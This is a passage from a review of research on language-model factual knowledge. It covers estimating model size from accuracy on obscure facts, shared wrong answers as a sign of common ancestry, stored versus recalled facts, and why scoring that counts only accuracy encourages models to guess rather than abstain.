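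After removing the floor and the doubtful questions, Sturgeon and Chan estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They saw the large change as evidence that the method was unreliable and did not present the new estimate as the true size. The fit to open models also got worse, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815 when only the floor was removed. Removing the floor made the scoring match the paper's description, but that scoring is not necessarily the best for estimating size.

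Li accepted the criticism. AI agents had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, and nobody had reviewed the work before it went online. Li then tried several combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, and the resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that it would not be honest to give a single point estimate, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

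The revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. It gives a range for every closed model:

| Source | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29.0 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Li argues that the new scoring leaves nothing to adjust, so nobody can tune it towards a preferred answer. That is a good reason for choosing it in advance, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A penalty of a quarter of a point fits the open models slightly better and gives an estimate of 3.0 or 4.1 trillion parameters, depending on the floor. Across all the penalties and floors in the revised paper, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion.

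The size estimate also depends on the data. When Li applied the no-penalty scoring to the first version's data, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters. The published interval accounts only for the scatter of open models around one fitted line, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The main findings about open models held up better. Sturgeon and Chan confirmed that accuracy on Li's questions rises with model size, with R² between 0.78 and 0.92 depending on the scoring, and that it predicts size better than scores on MMLU, GPQA or SimpleQA do. They also found that newer models don't know noticeably more than older ones of the same size. They considered the basic idea sound. The method can rank models roughly by how much they know, but it can't determine whether GPT-5.5 has 2 trillion parameters or 10 trillion.

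### Why models that abstain look smaller

If false answers aren't penalized, "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, so a model that abstains on facts it could have recalled looks smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. According to the formula, the first has about 1,100 billion parameters and the second about 49 billion.

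Anthropic probably didn't replace a model with one less than a twentieth of its size. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of questions correctly and 8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Sonnet 4 answered 15% correctly and 1% incorrectly, and abstained on about 85%. Sonnet 4 may still store many of the same facts, but these results can't show that, because an abstention looks the same whether the model has lost the fact or declines to give it.

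The estimates for the Claude Opus models show a similar decline, from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent abstention. Penalising false answers favours cautious models instead. With a penalty of two points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never abstains, drops from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

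The wording of the questions probably adds to the problem. Li's questions about researchers end with an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Epoch AI's "guessing game" instruction, which nearly eliminated abstentions on SimpleQA Verified, would be better for estimating model size.

Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds and describes all the estimates as "effective knowledge capacity", meaning the size of a typical open model that would score the same. This is easier to defend than a parameter count. It also allows for differences in training text, since a large model trained on few obscure documents would get a low estimate.

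### Shared wrong answers as a sign of common ancestry

False answers are also informative. Two unrelated models may both give the correct founding year of a town, but if both are wrong, there is no particular reason for their answers to match. Li therefore compared each pair of models on the questions that both had answered falsely, out of the 400 in tiers 5 and 6. The pair's hallucination similarity is the share of those questions on which both gave the same false answer.

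Among pairs of models from different companies with at least ten shared errors, the median similarity was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same false answer on 23 of 41 questions, which suggests that they use the same underlying model. Correct answers are weaker evidence of this, because strong models know many of the same facts. Of the questions that at least one of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly, 56% were answered correctly by both, although different companies trained them.

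Li treats a similarity of at least 0.30 as a sign of shared parameters if the correct answers also overlap heavily. A similarity between 0.10 and 0.30 suggests further training on a common base, and anything lower suggests a new training run. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same false answer on 8 of 9 questions, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were both wrong on 22 questions but never gave the same false answer, so Li infers that OpenAI probably retrained the model or substantially changed its base.

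That inference is weak, because the test misses models known to be related. Li checked six pairs with a publicly known connection. In four of them, there were at least ten questions that both models got wrong, and three of those four pairs scored below 0.10. For example, Nvidia built Nemotron 70B from Llama 3.1 70B, but the two gave the same false answer on only 1 of the 12 questions they both got wrong. Their correct answers overlapped by 81%, which did reveal the connection. Post-training can evidently change a model's wrong guesses while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

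High similarity is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that one model descends from another. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same false answer on 8 of 21 questions. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few would probably match this closely by chance. Models can also learn the same mistake from the same web page, or from text that another model wrote. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared many errors with models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, which Li thinks could come from training on the output of several models. Sturgeon and Chan did not check these results in detail.

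## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

A model may answer a closed-book question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Developers need a larger model or more mentions of the fact in the training text to fix the first problem, while better post-training or letting the model think longer may be enough to fix the second.

### Testing storage and recall separately

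Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. Two of the questions test encoding by giving the model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears, much as it would have appeared in training. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, the passage ends with a direct question, because post-trained models don't always continue a text as expected.

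Four closed-book questions then test recall without the passage. Two ask for the object of the fact and two ask for the subject, in different wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again:

| Test | What the model gets, shortened | Correct answer |
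|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Passage about the band, ending "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | The same passage, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, direct (two wordings) | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall, reverse (two wordings) | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |

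Each model answers each question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g = c / (c + i),

which leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers. A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding with thinking off, so that the model has less opportunity to work out the answer, but they test recall both ways. The results put each fact into one of five profiles:

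| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Suppose a model completes the passage with Paterson's name seven times out of eight. Its grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact. It also answers both direct questions correctly every time, but names Love and Money in only three of eight answers to one reverse question. Its grade on that question is 0.375, so the model doesn't know the fact. If thinking raises that grade above 0.5 and the grades on the other three questions stay above 0.5, the profile is recall with thinking. Otherwise it is a recall failure.

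### How much models store and how much they recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. These are the results for seven of them, as percentages of facts:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
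| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stores 98% of the facts and GPT-5 stores 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro cannot recall 26% of the facts despite having stored them, and the figure for GPT-5 is 34%. Thinking reduces these figures to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2, though newer, did worse than GPT-5 at both storage and recall.

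In Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models store more facts and recall a much larger share of the facts they store. As size rises from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, and the share of encoded facts recalled without thinking rises from 6% to 47%. Recall failures also rise, from 13% to 32%, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that size does more for storage than for recall. But the smallest model has few recall failures mainly because it has few stored facts to recall.

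### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Low accuracy on rare facts therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to store them.

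Reversing the question also makes recall harder. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Berglund and colleagues found a much larger asymmetry. They trained a model on sentences about invented celebrities that always gave the name before the description, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. When they gave the model the description, it was no more likely to produce her name than random words.

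How a model is trained affects this reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts appear rarely, as Zipf's law describes. They reduced it by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names in their original order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

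Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, because it disappears when the model only has to choose from four options. Reverse multiple-choice questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. However, a model can answer them using the link it learned in the forward direction. For example, if a question about Bobby Paterson lists Love and Money as an option, the model can recall from the band's name that he was its bassist. The multiple-choice results therefore show that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

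### Correct answers that models don't produce

The activation probes in *Inside-Out* also revealed facts that models had stored but could not recall. Gekhman and colleagues asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. When none of a model's 1,000 answers matched the answer key, they added the key's answer to the candidates.

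In 7.2% of questions on average, the model never produced a correct answer and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. Asking these questions more times would not help much. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answers that the models had failed to produce. The models were small, and a single error in marking the candidates can change whether a question counts as fully known.

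A model that answers a question wrongly can often complete the correct answer when given the start of it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't shrink in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Supplying a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

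The hint can also give the answer away. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that began the same type of answer and to which the model assigned about the same probability. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's top candidates for the first token. The four models continued the correct token more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore held some information about the answer, but the hint probably accounts for part of the improvement.

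### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model can learn a fact perfectly and still be unable to recall it when the prompt changes slightly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed this by training two copies of a 410-million-parameter model. One copy first trained on 1,000 capitals of invented countries, all in statements such as "The capital of A is B," while the other trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and answers. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new capitals, given only as statements.

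Both copies correctly completed statements about the new capitals more than 99% of the time. Neither had trained on list items such as "- Capital of X:". When prompted with one, the copy that had trained only on statements was right 0% of the time, while the other was right 97.7% of the time. The statement-only copy still scored 0% after four times as much second-stage training.

The successful copy had learned how to respond to a kind of prompt, and that skill carried over to new facts. First-stage training on currencies instead of capitals still raised accuracy on the list prompt to 90%, and training on incorrect capitals raised it to 64%. Jang and colleagues also raised the failing copy's accuracy from 0% to 96.3% by replacing its activations just before the answer with those from a successful prompt. The experiment shows that a model can store facts and completely fail to recall them,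 but it used small models learning simple invented facts, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

Post-training can also improve recall in models with real knowledge. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded models for answering correctly without thinking, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average across three sets of questions, and from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

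Before this training, the models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues infer that the training made stored answers more likely rather than adding facts, although some successes in 256 attempts will be lucky guesses. Training did not clearly help on SimpleQA, where all three models scored below 6% before and after. They rarely produced a correct answer to those questions, so the training had few correct answers to reward.

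### How thinking helps

Thinking is the most widely available way to recover stored facts. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be encoded but not directly known, compared with less than 20% of facts that were not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by 20 points for rare encoded facts and 11 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

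Thinking can help models recall simple facts, though it isn't obvious why, since the questions need no chain of reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using SimpleQA Verified and a set of 1,000 simple questions called EntityQuestions. For each question, it estimated the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, for k up to 100. Thinking raised that chance in every case and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified at some values of k. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

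More varied guesses could also raise the chance of getting at least one answer right. Calderon and colleagues checked for this by measuring how consistently models answered correctly. Models trained to think were more consistent when they did, which more varied guessing would not explain. When the Gemma models were only prompted to think step by step, they were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all right.

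Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the additional computation, regardless of the text's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with thinking off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less, so switching to thinking mode does not explain the whole improvement. On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and it never matched real thinking across the full range of attempts.

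The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking off. These facts helped much more than filler of the same length. For example, without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. With filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

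But the model may also state false facts while thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, its final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts in its thinking were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Difficult questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy without them, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no effect, but random variation in the accuracies also lowers the slope, so the true effect may be smaller.

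Models may also need training to reason in ways that help them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason did not, by default, reason as well as they could on factual questions, and that reinforcement learning could improve this reasoning.

### Whether recall is now the bottleneck

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the factual accuracy of frontier models. That conclusion depends partly on their definitions. They credit a model with storing a fact if it passes either encoding test, but with knowing it only if it passes all four recall tests. Without thinking, GPT-5 passes all four for 65% of the facts it encodes, but passes the two that use direct questions for 83%. With thinking, the figure for direct questions rises to about 95%. The remaining 5% of encoded facts is close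 to the 4% of all facts that GPT-5 fails to encode, so recall and encoding failures are about equally common when someone asks a direct question with thinking on.

The choice of facts also favours high encoding rates. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could also test small models. Even their rare facts come from the first paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and they say the findings may not apply to other sources.

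The encoding test may also overestimate storage, because a passage can help a model infer the answer. The passage about Love and Money, for example, gives the band's city, its founding year and the names of three other members. Calderon and colleagues had a language model reject facts that were easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Encoding also stayed near its maximum for the best models when the pass mark rose from 0.5 to 0.99. This makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, but a model that can reliably infer an answer from the passage would still pass. Running the test on events after a model's training ended would show how often models infer answers this way.

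Larger models still do better on harder questions. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Smith and colleagues also found that larger models were better at recalling scholarly references. Neither study tested whether the models had stored the facts, so the larger models may have done better because they stored more facts, recalled more of those they had stored, or both, as the Gemma results suggest.

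On average, thinking raised scores on Li's questions only slightly, although DeepSeek V4 Pro gained much more. If the models had stored most of the missing answers, thinking should usually have recovered more of them. This suggests that most of the missing answers were not stored, but the evidence is indirect, because thinking also fails to recover many facts that models have stored.

The two sets of findings are compatible if the largest models store and easily recall very common facts, store many moderately rare facts but recall them only with help, and never store many of the rarest. WikiProfile mostly covers the first two groups, while many of Li's hardest questions are probably about facts in the third. A larger model would store some of the facts in the third group, and better post-training or thinking would mainly help models recall facts in the second. To find out how large each group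 is, researchers would need to run the encoding test on facts as obscure as Li's.

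## Why a missing fact becomes a false answer

When they lack a fact or can't recall it, many models usually give a false answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proposed a two-stage explanation in a September 2025 preprint, which was published in *Nature* in 2026. First, pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text. Second, developers judge models mostly by tests that can give a point for a guess but never for "I don't know", so post-training leaves much of the guessing in place.

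### Generating true statements is harder than recognising them

Telling true statements from false ones is easier than writing true ones, so a model that can't tell which of 365 dates is someone's birthday can't reliably write the right one. Kalai and colleagues expressed this as an inequality for base models, which have finished pretraining but had no post-training.

Let V be the set of valid statements a model might plausibly generate, E the set of false ones, and |V| and |E| their sizes. A statement x has probability p(x) in the training text, which is assumed to contain no falsehoods, and the base model generates x with probability p̂(x). The error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates a statement in E.

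Any base model can also serve as a classifier. It labels x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and false otherwise. Its test is an even mix of valid statements, as frequent as they are in the training text, and false statements picked at random from E. If err_iiv is the share it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

If A is the set of statements above the threshold, the last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in A and the share of its training text that does.

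The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, which the proof covers separately. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. False statements above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a share r of the training text. Valid statements are half of the test, so this adds r/2 to err_iiv. The share of the model's output below the threshold is within δ of r. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, must be false. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

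Suppose the training text states many people's birthdays equally often, and a base model has learned 80% of them. For each person in the other 20%, the model gives all 365 dates equal probability.

- Each person has one valid date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or 0.3%.
- Every date for an unlearned person falls just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects 20% of the valid statements, which are half the test, and err_iiv is 10%.
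- Statements above the threshold make up 80% of both the training text and the output, so δ is 0.

The inequality gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The true rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The same result holds for answers to questions, with |V|/|E| replaced by the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question.

### Estimating what is missing from facts that appear once

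To apply the inequality to real training text, we need to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to make this kind of estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. To see why, imagine that any one of the 1,000 was caught last. It would have belonged to a new species only if no other butterfly in the catch shared its species, which is true of 50 of them.

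Kalai and Vempala first applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version adds questions and abstentions. It assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and no other fact helps to predict it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

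err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any question.

In Kalai and colleagues' birthday example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Even if δ is zero, the correction terms lower this guaranteed minimum to about 8% with a million training examples, but only to about 19% with a billion.

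The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The singletons, people whose birthdays appear once, only indicate how many such people there are, and the proof allows the model to memorise all of the singletons' birthdays. The key step is that training can't depend on a birthday the model never encountered, so we can treat that birthday as if it were chosen at random after training has finished.

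Real base models should have higher error rates than the bound, because they don't memorise facts after one mention. BLOOM answered only a quarter of quiz questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant. Kalai and colleagues prove that an ideal learner could reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate, so a stronger bound would need assumptions about how real models learn and forget.

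The denominator of the singleton rate, N, counts statements rather than people. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4%. The error rate also weights questions about each person by how often that person's birthday appears in the training text, so users who ask mostly about obscure people would get a higher share of false answers.

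### Why the bound does not apply to a model that abstains

Both bounds subtract δ, so they are useful only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ "calibrated". This requires only that the model's output and its training text have about the same share of statements to which the model assigns a probability above one threshold. This property is narrower than agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

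Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 80% of the training text but only 70% of the model's output. Raising the probabilities of all these statements by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the average prediction error. The rate at which the error changes with that factor is δ, so if the model can make this adjustment, training can keep reducing the error until δ reaches zero. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

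A finished product doesn't have to keep δ small. In the birthday example, suppose post-training teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about the 20% of people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. It now makes no errors, and all of its output is above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, so δ rises from 0 to 20% and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a simple program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would be a very poor model of its training text.

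### Testing the bound by changing the training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate and measured how often models generated false statements. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. Each model trained on 10,000 statements that listed a film's actors, title, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The gap between the two rates is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

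They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, a lower singleton rate meant fewer false statements. To test the role of calibration, they made it worse by repeating some of the training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training, the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, although the singleton rate of the data stayed the same.

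The result was weaker for GPT-2, whose design is closer to current chatbots. Repeating examples at the end of training made these models hallucinate more, and repeating them at the start reduced hallucination by only 8% to 10%. The gains also came in biographies that the models wrote unprompted, where a model can make fewer errors by writing mainly about the people it has learned best. When Miao and Kearns asked for particular details, repetition did not clearly improve accuracy, and the T5 model was slightly less accurate than one trained normally.

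### When common facts crowd out rare ones

Miao and Kearns warn that a model might produce the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified one of its internal features.

Common facts can displace similar but rarer ones when models train on ordinary text, too. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. It may explain why Gemma 2 9B answered "BMW" when asked about the Volvo B58, and why Llama 3.2 1B kept citing Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*.

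The singleton bound can't predict errors of this kind, because it treats facts as unrelated and every false answer as equally likely. In practice, a false answer is often a true answer to a more common question. This makes it look more plausible than a random guess, and the model may be more confident in it. Overshadowing can also lead a model to give a false answer when it has stored the correct one.

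### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a base model on example answers can introduce further errors. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first, but that hallucination rose with more training. Miao and Kearns cite another 2024 study that also found more hallucination after fine-tuning on unfamiliar material.

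A likely reason is that an example answer containing a fact the model doesn't know trains it to produce a specific name or date that nothing in its parameters supports, and it may then do the same with other questions. An example containing a fact it already knows trains it to answer from that knowledge instead. The early improvement fits this explanation if the model learns the format of a good answer before it memorises the unfamiliar facts, though other explanations are possible.

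Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also overwrite old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found with invented biographies. Fine-tuning may therefore create gaps in a model's knowledge while making it more willing to guess. Developers could avoid both problems by fine-tuning on answers the base model already knows, and on "I don't know" for questions it can't answer.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

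Post-training could teach models to abstain whenever they lack a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this, because they compete on tests that count only correct answers. On such a test, wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, no matter how unsure the model is. Even a wild guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

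OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues published alongside the preprint, show what accuracy leaves out:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| False | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

Ranked by accuracy, the older o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

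Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used by influential leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6 points, while one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding another hallucination test won't change much if the main tests still reward guessing.

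A penalty for false answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a false one loses L points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability c can expect

c − L(1 − c)

points from answering. This is positive only if c is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
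| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

At 60% confidence, a model should guess if the penalty for a false answer is 1 point and abstain if it is 3. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, a test designer needs a penalty of t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If false answers score zero and "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence.

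### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, contrasts a wrong expansion of an abbreviation with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Under a fixed penalty of 1 point, a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is far too low a threshold for stating a lift's weight limit.

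Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test question to include an "open rubric", which explains how errors and abstentions will be scored. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will do best under others, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty in the question means that one model can in principle do best under all of them by adjusting its confidence threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. They propose adding open rubrics to the established tests of coding, science and mathematics, because developers compete on those scores.

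In the lecture, Kalai presented a case study with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers the same question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. It returns the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. According to Horokh and Rizzo, the safeguard made the models abstain more and hallucinate less, but lowered their accuracy. It reduced a model's score under the usual closed rubric but raised it under an open rubric that gave credit for abstaining.

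The safeguard was bound to lower accuracy, because it can withhold correct answers but never add them. Its gain under the open rubric is more informative. If it removes *a* correct answers and *b* false ones, it raises the score whenever the penalty *L* exceeds *a*/*b*. At modest penalties, it therefore helps only if disagreement between two answers is a good sign that the model is wrong, as it evidently was here.

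The case study shows that open rubrics would give developers who want high scores a reason to use such a safeguard, but not that developers would respond by training models to hallucinate less. It's also unclear how much leaderboards matter. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of SimpleQA, while most major tests still gave no credit for abstaining, so even if leaderboards discourage abstention, they don't prevent a developer from training for it.

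### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

An open rubric works as intended only if models take the penalty into account. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that stated the rubric about as clearly as possible. One version gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, and instructed the model to maximise its expected score. Under those rules, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident.

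Models generally don't adjust their behaviour that precisely. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked models for both an answer and a confidence level while raising the stated penalty for wrong answers. The models still rarely abstained, so their scores became strongly negative. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. But scores on a set of very hard academic questions improved when the researchers discarded answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that their decisions didn't reflect.

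Other experiments had more mixed results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their scores. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In another experiment, an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. The four models in Kalai's case study, which all abstained more under the open rubric, may therefore have been responding to the mention of abstention rather than to the number of points at stake.

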